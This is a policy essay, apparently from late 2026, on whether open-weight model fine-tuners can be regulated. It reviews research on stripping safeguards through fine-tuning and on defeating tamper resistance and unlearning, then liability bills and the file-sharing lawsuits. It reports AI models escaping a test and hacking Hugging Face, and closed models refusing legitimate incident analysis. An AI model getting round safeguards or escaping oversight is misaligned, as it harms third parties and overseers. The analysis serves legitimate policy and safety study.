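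Many later papers take this effect for granted. For example, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that fine-tuning easily degrades safety, even when the data is entirely harmless or the fine-tuner trains only a small adapter. "Can degrade" would be more accurate, because researchers have had trouble producing the effect reliably in recent experiments.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, studied how to repair damaged adapters and found that harmless data damaged safety in some setups but not in others. To get a dependable effect, they made one training example in twenty unsafe. Compliance with harmful requests then rose from 2.7% to 60.6% in a small Llama model and from 2.5% to 48.9% in a small Gemma model. A careless hobbyist who collects training data from the internet without reading it could easily include a few unsafe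 examples, and a few seem to be enough to damage safety.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the most careful study of fine-tuning on harmless data, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. The models generally became less safe during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. After the fifth and last pass, when the models were best at their new tasks and a user would most likely keep them, the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start, two were about as safe as before, and one was safer.

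The study also found that some apparent damage came from how researchers measure safety. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. The automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The results also varied with the set of test questions and with whether the judge looked for harmful content or for compliance.

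These experiments all use models that researchers made for the purpose. Audits of models that people have published are rare. The most useful is by Han and Takahashi, who found that safety scores varied widely from one fine-tune to the next. Scores for assistance with cyberattacks varied even more. They dropped by 4.8 points on average, or by about 0.6 excluding Meta's raw base model. One fine-tune was 30 points worse than the original and another was 16 points better.

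The public fine-tunes' scores for general knowledge and reasoning, again excluding the base model, fell by about 9 points on average, compared with 3 for safety. Many hobbyists' models are a bit worse than the models they started from.

These findings don't show how common unsafe fine-tunes are. Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models and chose mainly well-documented ones, deliberately including some whose makers had tried to weaken safety. A random sample might be more or less safe. For now, a regulator that wanted to act against accidentally damaged models would have no reliable estimate of how many there are, and its choice of test could determine whether a particular model counted as damaged.

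### Willingness and ability

A refusal test measures whether a model will answer, but not whether the answer is any good. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that an altered model keep its general ability, harmfulness scores rose further, but some of the models behind those scores may have been too badly damaged to be useful. An adapter that only removes refusals also adds no new knowledge, so if the original model can't give correct instructions for a dangerous procedure, the altered version will give wrong ones.

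Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied two kinds of harmful fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One only removes refusals, while the other also tries to make the model better at dangerous work, in this case biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

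OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had rated below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a High rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss improved substantially in biology, mostly because it had stopped refusing and had learned to use a web browser well. It scored higher than o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and lower on all the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

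In hacking, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing, because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of the tests. Extra training slightly improved results on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps of an attack, every version failed every time unless it got hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

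According to OpenAI's model card, the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this well-funded fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it lists several ways it may have underestimated the risk. For example, its training data was fairly small, and it did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training.

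In the study, removing refusals from one model in mid-2025 exposed abilities that were not yet alarming, and spending a great deal of money added little to them. This does not show that open-weight models in general are safe to alter. The small gain from spending is reassuring about private individuals, though, because they do not have millions of dollars to spend. An individual fine-tuner can usually change only how willing a model is to comply, since its abilities come from the original developer.

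That ability has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The two ends of the new range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A hundred-million-token attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

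*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also found the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6. The gap seems similar outside hacking, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put it at four to eight months for general capability.

AISI notes several limits to its estimate. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so those models may be slightly better than they appeared. AISI also measured the gap against closed models released up to February 2026. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April, and AISI does not claim that open-weight developers will match those on the same schedule. The Decoder reported that the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British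 and American test but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

The open-weight models that AISI tested rarely refused hacking tasks, so fine-tuners have had little safety training to remove in that area. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but complied after being asked a few more times. Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without objecting. An adapter that removes refusals makes more difference in biology, where gpt-oss did refuse the most explicit questions.

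### What the altered model adds to other means

People who defend open-weight models often reply that the dangerous information is available anyway. They argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk rather than its total helpfulness to a criminal. Marginal risk is how much more the criminal can do with the model than with textbooks, search engines, other open-weight models or a closed model tricked into answering.

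OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. It judged the added risk to be small because, on most of its biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) makes a similar point about hacking: researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere once such models are freely available.

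The argument is right to compare an altered model with what people could do without it, since it would make little sense to ban a model for repeating what is in a library book. But the answer depends on who is using the model. An experienced security researcher who can find flaws unaided gains some speed, while a teenager who can't program may gain an ability that no library book would have provided.

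The argument is also weaker when applied to a long series of releases. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after fifteen releases capability has more than doubled. OpenAI's researchers themselves warn that small steps could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one release being responsible, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

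The main reply is that marginal risk grows with capability, because models improve every few months while textbooks and search engines improve slowly. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, argues in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that removing safeguards can do more harm when the model is more capable. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects open-weight models to be able to carry out attacks before long like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

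I find this reply persuasive for hacking, where AISI has measured rapid improvement.

 It has less support in biology, where the gpt-oss study is more than a year old and covers a much weaker generation of models.

The comparison should also count the benefits of models that refuse less. Hugging Face first tried to investigate that break-in with closed models, but they refused to analyse the attackers' code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and Uren recounts that the work took hours rather than the usual days. Some people remove refusals so they can use a model for this kind of work.

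The marginal risk from one fine-tuner, as distinct from the original release, depends on whether others have already published altered versions of the model. The first person to publish one may make a real difference to people who couldn't have altered the model themselves, but the tenth adds almost nothing because similar versions are already available. Someone removed Gemma 4's safeguards within an hour and a half of its release, so a rule that stopped most fine-tuners but not the quickest would hardly change what was available.

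## Can duties on the original developer control what others do to its model?

A model's abilities come mostly from its original developer, so a lawmaker who cannot find an individual fine-tuner might reasonably regulate the developer instead. Any duty has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights, because after that it no longer controls the model. A law could require the developer to make the model hard to retrain, to test it in the form an attacker would use, or to release it under a licence that forbids abuse. It could also make the developer pay for harm that modified versions cause.

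### Making a model hard to retrain

Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards, or to remain without dangerous knowledge, when someone retrains it. Researchers have mostly tried to add it after the main training.

One approach is to simulate the attack during training, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues did in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how much of the safeguard is lost. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the cycle many times. The team reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

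A real attacker can choose an attack that the developer did not prepare for. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published attacks on two defences of this general type, with small changes to the setup. Sometimes randomly reordering the training examples was enough to defeat a defence. They warned that such defences are very hard to test, and that a developer can easily come to trust one that does not work.

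Another approach is unlearning, in which the developer trains the finished model to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, for instance by scrambling its internal signals whenever the subject comes up. This suppresses the knowledge but does not erase it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous abilities in models treated with a leading unlearning method by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples.

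Results from 2026 are no better, since none of the five hardened models in the *TamperBench* comparison withstood every attack. A law requiring refusals to survive fine-tuning would therefore set a standard that nobody knows how to build a model to meet.

California's SB 1000, on labelling AI-generated content, raises the same problem. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* quotes the bill's requirement that a disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", and points out that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the labelling away. The requirement applies only as far as it is "technically feasible". If that phrase excuses open-weight developers, the requirement doesn't bind them, and if it doesn't excuse them, they may be unable to publish their models in California. A general duty to make models tamper-resistant would leave developers with the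 same uncertainty.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned a subject has nothing for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the most encouraging experiment on tamper resistance so far. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only how they filtered the data and which defences they added afterwards.

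The filter first searched for terms associated with biological threats, which took little computing, to flag suspicious documents. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

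The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens. Defences added after initial training broke down more than ten times sooner.

In computing terms, 300 million tokens is not a lot. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the attack took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

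which is about three days' work for hardware that sustains 50 trillion operations a second. The harder task is to collect the text, which would fill more than 2,000 novels and has to be about the right subject. That would stop nearly every hobbyist and most criminals. But a single capable person who did it could publish the result, and everyone else could download it.

Filtering also has limits that more filtering would not remove. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI's gpt-oss had improved in biology partly by learning to browse the web. The experiment also used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary science. The tests measured knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

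Filtering training data suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small set of specialist documents. It works less well for hacking, since a model learns to break software largely by learning how software works, and no developer will filter out programming. Filtering is even less useful against an adapter that makes a model abusive or hateful, because almost any text model has the vocabulary for it.

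Developers have already tried filtering the training data of image models, but users could keep using earlier versions. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model, after removing sexual material from its training data. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5, which they already had, and within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

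A duty to filter the most dangerous biology out of training data would still be worth having. It costs little, it doesn't require finding the individuals who fine-tune the model, and it leaves anyone who removes the refusals with a less dangerous model.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

A regulator could assume that others will remove a model's refusals, and require testing of what the model can do without them. The developer or an outside tester would remove the safeguards from a private copy, give it useful tools and perhaps extra training in a dangerous field, and test whether its capabilities exceed a set limit. If they did, the developer could not publish the weights. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily before it released gpt-oss.

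Testing only the model as released would miss the versions that others modify. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* considers the objection that government reviews of open-weight models are therefore futile, since the tested model may be reasonably safe while "the models used by bad actors will be different ones". In one example, a researcher asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The article rejects the objection because people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them through the company's own service or by distillation (training another model on their answers).

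That reply shows that closed models have a similar weakness, though a company that runs its own model can at least close a customer's account. The objection is a reason to test an open-weight model with its guardrails removed, and the reply does not justify testing it with them on.

Any developer that can train a large model can afford to test a version without refusals, because removing them is very cheap. OpenAI's harder test, which has a budget in the millions, would seriously burden a university or a small company, but the cheaper test comes close to measuring what a private individual could do.

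A bigger difficulty is that a test happens once, while the weights stay available indefinitely. People may later find better ways to prompt the model, connect it to new tools or train it on data collected after the release. A developer can allow for this by setting the limit lower than today's tests would justify, but nobody knows how much lower it should be.

The testing duty also does little to prevent harms that need no unusual capability. Any good image model can produce sexual images of real people after a little fine-tuning, so a limit would either rule out all good open-weight image models or allow all of them. Testing is more useful for hacking and biology, where models differ widely in what they can do. Even there, it affects only whether the weights are released. After release, the test gives the developer no added influence over individual fine-tuners.

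### Licence terms

Developers already attach conditions to many open-weight models, and a law could require them to. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its recent Llama models forbids a long list of harmful uses. It also forbids removing safety measures, which on its face covers every Llama model on a model hub that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. If someone breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and that person must then delete the model.

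Other developers impose almost no restrictions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute the work. It also asks users, in a short usage policy, to obey the law. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Removing the refusals from either model breaks no term, and anyone who dislikes Meta's terms can start from one of these models instead.

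To enforce a licence, a developer must sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. The copyright claim is uncertain because copyright protects human authorship, and an automatic process produced the weights. A contract binds only people who accepted its terms, and someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may never have seen them. Even if the developer proved infringement or breach, it would have trouble showing a financial loss from one hobbyist's adapter. It also has little commercial reason to sue enthusiastic users of its model.

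No developer appears to have sued a private person for altering an open-weight model or removing its safeguards. The nearest precedent is from March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed an individual programmer's download tool, but the weights kept circulating. That dispute was about distributing leaked copies, an easier case for the developer than modification because Meta had never given the public permission to have the weights.

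Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no technical way to switch off a copy on somebody's computer. A licence does give a model hub a clear reason to remove an upload when the developer complains. Without such a complaint, compliance depends on the goodwill of users, many of whom chose a model because they did not want restrictions.

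### Liability for modified versions and SB 1047

Liability makes the developer bear some of the cost of what others do with its model, without requiring it to control them, in the hope that it will release models more carefully. The most detailed attempt to impose such liability was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

In its final form, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Responsibility for a modified version depended on the size of the modification. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the fine-tuner was its developer. Anything smaller was a "covered model derivative", which the original developer's duties still covered. The adapter in the earlier example took about 4 × 10^18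 operations and would have needed more than seven million times as much computing for responsibility to pass to the fine-tuner.

*Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which explains an earlier draft, tells the modifier, "You do not need to do anything at all." An individual modifier was completely exempt. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

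Open-model developers and their allies objected strongly. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights by making them liable for others' harmful modifications and misuse. This was partly right. A developer's responsibility for others' actions depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, so liability was not automatic. But nobody could tell a developer what reasonable care would mean for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes, so a cautious lawyer might well have concluded that the only safe course was not to release it.

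*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raised a different worry, that an unelected board could change the threshold at which it supervised fine-tuning, and small teams might one day have to hire auditors. Legislators later amended the bill to abolish that board but gave a successor similar power over the thresholds. They also limited the bill's shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled, in response to a complaint.

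The immediate effect on open weights would have been small, because no open-weight model at the time had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25. The objectors worried mainly about larger future models. Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, saying the bill regulated the most expensive models even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

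SB 53, the California law that followed, lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) proposed protecting open-weight developers by regulating only deployment, not release. Deployment here means running a model in a product or service, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do with their main models, while release means publishing the weights. An advantage of this proposal is that it attaches duties to the activity that can actually hurt someone. But the person who deploys an open-weight model may be an individual at home, and enforcement would then depend entirely on finding that person.

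Liability works best on a company that has money, has assets a court can reach, and would lose something by giving up open release. Developers usually earn little directly from weights they give away, so even a modest risk of a large judgment could persuade them to keep the next model private. That would reduce what individuals can get from those developers, but it would remove harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

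### Federal proposals in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced models, though Congress has become much more active since the summer. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

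*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking.
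- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

These rules are for companies. An earlier FRONTIER text from July, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts money spent on fine-tuning and modification as AI development spending. That could matter to a firm that spends heavily on adapting other people's models, but an individual's spending on electricity would be too small to matter. The penalties were also set for companies, with a maximum of $1 million per violation per day according to the July summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*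 (2026). The summary also describes emergency orders against frontier developers in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a company from running a model on its own servers, but it would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is the part of the act that matters most for open weights. Critics say it would make developers liable for versions that others later fine-tune, and that this would end open release. Hashim and colleagues describe the rule as holding developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". On that description, the critics' conclusion depends on whether a model still counts as the developer's own after someone else retrains it.

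Whether the rule covers modified versions also depends on whose intentions count. When a refusal-free model writes malware at its user's request, it does what the user intended but not what the developer intended. The rule more naturally fits an AI agent that does something nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's systems. If the rule extends to modified versions with no limit on the developer's responsibility, the critics are probably right about the effect. No company could estimate or insure against the cost of everything strangers might do with a model over its lifetime. Legislators could avoid the problem by excluding harm that the developer could not have prevented with reasonable care.

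The sponsors' arguments for the bill concern the developer's own conduct and do not answer the complaint about open release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other firms. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used, and wants outsiders to check. Beyer invited criticism of the outline. The sponsors followed it with a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, so the wording may still change.

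The FRONTIER Act will have to wait for the next Congress. The present one ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Companies are also promoting alternatives. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

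### Three options and a safe harbour

Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the European Union and Britain, set out three broad options for policymakers. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, regulate the original developers so that modifications do less harm, or, without new regulation, clarify how existing injury law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

They mainly favour the second option, and would keep direct rules on modifiers in reserve for cases where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that duties on developers are unlikely to deal with every risk, may leave a regulator unable to step in when a developer's measures fail, and may push developers to restrict modifications too much.

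One of the paper's examples is a duty to limit certain modifications. A company can do that when customers fine-tune a model through its own service, because it can inspect the training data and refuse the job. It has no comparable control over changes to open-weight models. By the paper's test, direct rules on modifiers would therefore be easiest to justify for open-weight models, but they would also be hardest to enforce there.

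A legal safe harbour could make duties on open-weight developers more workable. The law would list what a developer must do, such as filtering the most dangerous biology from the training data, testing the model without its safeguards and publishing the results. A developer that complied would not be liable for what others later did to the model. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, took a related approach, giving developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private standards body had certified them.

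The advantage is that developers would know in advance what the law required, which was unclear under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care. Because they can't control what strangers do with a model, they would be judged on their own conduct instead. Small developers would also have a reason to run tests that they might otherwise skip. But a fixed list goes out of date quickly in this field, and companies would lobby to keep it short. People harmed by an altered model might also get no compensation, since the developer would be immune and the fine-tuner would be unknown or unable to pay. Congress or a state could reduce these problems by having a regulator revise the list every year and by denying protection to a developer that hid a bad test result.

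Much of the industry opposes going further. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering whether to ban or limit open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, observes that the companies seemed to recognise that holding such models back would damage the wider AI ecosystem. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had attracted attention, and Anthropic had not signed by the end of the month. These positions match the companies' commercial interests quite closely: Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic has never released one. The letter's supporters have a good case against a general ban, which would also face a free-speech challenge in the United States, but their case against a duty to test is weaker.

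### Foreign developers and models already released

An individual can start from a model made outside the United States, and many people already build on Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest open-weight models for hacking in 2026 have come from two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. An American duty on original developers would apply to these companies only if they had business in the United States that a court could threaten. The European Union's rules formally apply to any provider whose model Europeans can download, but a company with no office, staff or revenue in Europe could ignore a fine.

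Governments could forbid domestic companies to use foreign models that have not passed government tests. Large firms would probably obey, and a foreign developer that wanted their business might then agree to testing. The ban would have little effect on a hobbyist who had downloaded the weights from a foreign site. Strict duties on American developers could also make matters worse if they led those developers to stop publishing their models and left individuals with models from companies that do no testing.

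Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that foreign developers may care about the danger, but the company spent the delay on safeguards that outsiders then removed. There is no international agreement to filter training data and test models without their safeguards. Such an agreement would have done more good than the delay, and it could appeal to China, whose own companies and hospitals would be among the targets of an altered model.

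Duties on developers come too late for models already released. Meta can't add tamper resistance to the copies of Llama 3.3 on people's computers, and a new liability rule would not remove those copies. More models will have been released by the time any federal law takes effect. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, then by the time those measures began, people would have had about a year to freely download models that hack as well as the best closed ones did when the act became law.

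Those older models will become less dangerous as defenders get better tools and repair the flaws the models can find. This is truer of hacking than of biology, where a working recipe for a weapon doesn't go out of date. Duties on developers can therefore still limit how much more capable the next altered model is than the ones people already have, provided the original developer is somewhere the law applies.

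## What did legal action against people who shared files achieve?

Developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, even if the law requires it, so a government might pursue those people instead. The music industry has pursued individuals on a larger scale than anyone else. From 2003 to 2008 it sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 Americans for sharing songs. The law clearly covered them, investigators could identify many of them, and the penalties were severe, yet tens of millions of people went on sharing.

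### From an internet address to a name

BitTorrent, the best-known file-sharing system, has no central store of files. Someone who wants to share a film publishes a small file or link that identifies the film's pieces. The people downloading or sharing the film form a group called a swarm. Each user's software gets a list of the others' internet addresses, connects to them directly, fetches the pieces it lacks and sends out pieces it has. Most people who download a film therefore also upload parts of it and reveal their address to strangers.

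An investigator can join the swarm like anyone else, request a piece, check that it belongs to the film, and record the address and the time. Public records show which internet provider controls the address, but only the provider knows which customer was using it. TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025) describes the next steps in the United States. The rights holder sues an unnamed "John Doe" and obtains a subpoena that makes the provider hand over the account holder's details. The rights holder can then offer a settlement or name the person in the lawsuit. It has to act quickly because providers delete their records of who used which address, which Comcast keeps for 180 days.

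The name linked to an internet address is the subscriber's, and the subscriber may not be the person who shared the film. A household or a coffee shop usually has one address for many users. TorrentFreak's *Copyright Troll Files Over 1000 Piracy Lawsuits in Half a Year* (2019) recounts a 2018 federal appeals court ruling, *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, that being the registered subscriber is not enough on its own to make someone the infringer. A user can also connect through a VPN, a service that relays traffic so that others sharing the file see only the service's address. If the VPN company keeps no records, the investigator cannot identify the user by subpoena.

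### The record industry's suits

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) first sued the companies behind file-sharing software, starting with Napster in 1999. It won most of those cases, but users moved to new services each time. In September 2003 it filed its first 261 suits against users of file-sharing networks. Most of what follows about the campaign comes from a history by the digital-rights group EFF (2008), which opposed the RIAA in court.

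At first the RIAA used a provision of copyright law to subpoena internet providers for users' names without suing anyone. It had issued more than 3,000 of these subpoenas by December 2003, when an appeals court ruled that the provision did not apply to files on users' own computers. The RIAA then switched to John Doe suits, which a judge had to supervise, and filed 5,460 of them in 2004. Court supervision gave people a chance to object but did not slow the campaign much.

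The RIAA made some embarrassing mistakes. It accused a grandmother with a Macintosh of using software that ran only on Windows, and it sued a woman who had died months earlier. Some universities also refused to forward its letters to students. The University of Central Arkansas constantly reassigned network addresses and kept no record of them, so a subpoena would have produced no names.

Most people settled, usually for $3,000 to $5,000 according to MediaPost (2008), although EFF gives a range of up to $11,000. Hiring a lawyer generally cost more than settling, even for someone with a good defence. The RIAA also offered an amnesty to people who confessed, deleted their music and promised to stop. Only 1,108 people signed before the RIAA withdrew the offer in April 2004.

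Juries awarded large damages against two people who went to trial. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas, later Thomas-Rasset, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge threw out that verdict over a faulty jury instruction, and two more juries awarded $1.92 million and $1.5 million. An appeals court restored the $222,000 in 2012, which Thomas-Rasset said she could not pay. In 2009 a jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student, to pay $675,000 over 30 songs. A judge cut the award to $67,500, but an appeals court reinstated the full amount in 2011 and upheld it in 2013. The industry showed it could win at trial, but neither verdict brought it much money.

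The RIAA sued or threatened 35,000 people over five years, E-Commerce Times reported, and by the end of 2008 it had decided to stop bringing new suits.

### The expected penalty

A simple calculation suggests why so many people carried on. The expected penalty is the chance of being sued multiplied by what a suit usually costs. EFF cites a survey by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, which estimated that more than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing software in early 2004. The chance of being sued that year was therefore roughly

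5,460 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.000273

or about one in 3,700. With settlements between $3,000 and $11,000, the expected penalty for a year of file-sharing was

0.000273 × $3,000 ≈ $0.82

0.000273 × $11,000 ≈ $3.00

The campaign took legal action against 35,000 of 20 million file sharers over five years, or about one in 570. The expected cost to each file sharer was $5 to $19 for the whole period, when a single song cost 99 cents on iTunes.

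These are averages, and the risk was uneven. The RIAA went after people who offered files to others, so someone who only downloaded faced little risk. If all the suits targeted the most active tenth of users, their expected penalty was ten times the average, or $8 to $30 a year. The calculation also leaves out worry, lost time and the small chance of a ruinous verdict. People often overestimate rare dangers they hear about in the news, and newspapers gave a lot of space to cases like that of a twelve-year-old girl in New York whose family paid $2,000.

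The RIAA could have raised the expected penalty by suing more people or by demanding more from each. For the expected penalty to reach $100 a year at the 2004 rate of suits, the average settlement would have had to be about $366,000. Juries awarded sums like that, but hardly any defendant could pay them. Suing more people would have worked better, but each suit took lawyers' time and produced more bad publicity.

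### Whether the suits changed behaviour

The early evidence conflicted. Pew found that the share of American internet users who admitted downloading music fell from 29% in March 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, but it acknowledged that some respondents may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. The monitoring firm Big Champagne, which measured activity on the networks instead of relying on self-reports, reported that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

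This growth is good evidence that the suits did not stop file-sharing. EFF goes further and takes it as proof that the campaign failed, but broadband was spreading quickly at the time, and sharing might have grown faster without the suits. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, was more careful when quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). He accepted that the suits had deterred some people, but suggested that they may only have moved to less public ways of sharing, such as among friends.

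The most informative study of the American suits, by Sudip Bhattacharjee and three other economists, tracked the files that about 2,000 people shared on a file-sharing network in 2003 and 2004, as the legal threats grew. The heaviest sharers cut back sharply, but plenty of music remained available. People could still find popular songs because they needed only one remaining source.

Sweden provides a cleaner test because a new law suddenly raised the risk of getting caught. From 1 April 2009, rights holders could obtain the identity of suspected infringers. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change. During the first six months, Swedish internet traffic was 16% lower and music sales were 36% higher than they would otherwise have been. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities and rights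 holders made little use of the law.

The study used total internet traffic to estimate piracy, so it could not show how much of the drop was in illegal files. It also covered only three countries, so something else that happened in Sweden that spring could have affected the results. Even so, the timing is persuasive evidence that the law had an effect. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) says that a Swedish internet exchange reported a significant drop in traffic the day after the law took effect, before anyone could have been punished. People reacted to what they expected the law to do, and went back to sharing when it seemed to do little.

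### Warnings in France and the United States

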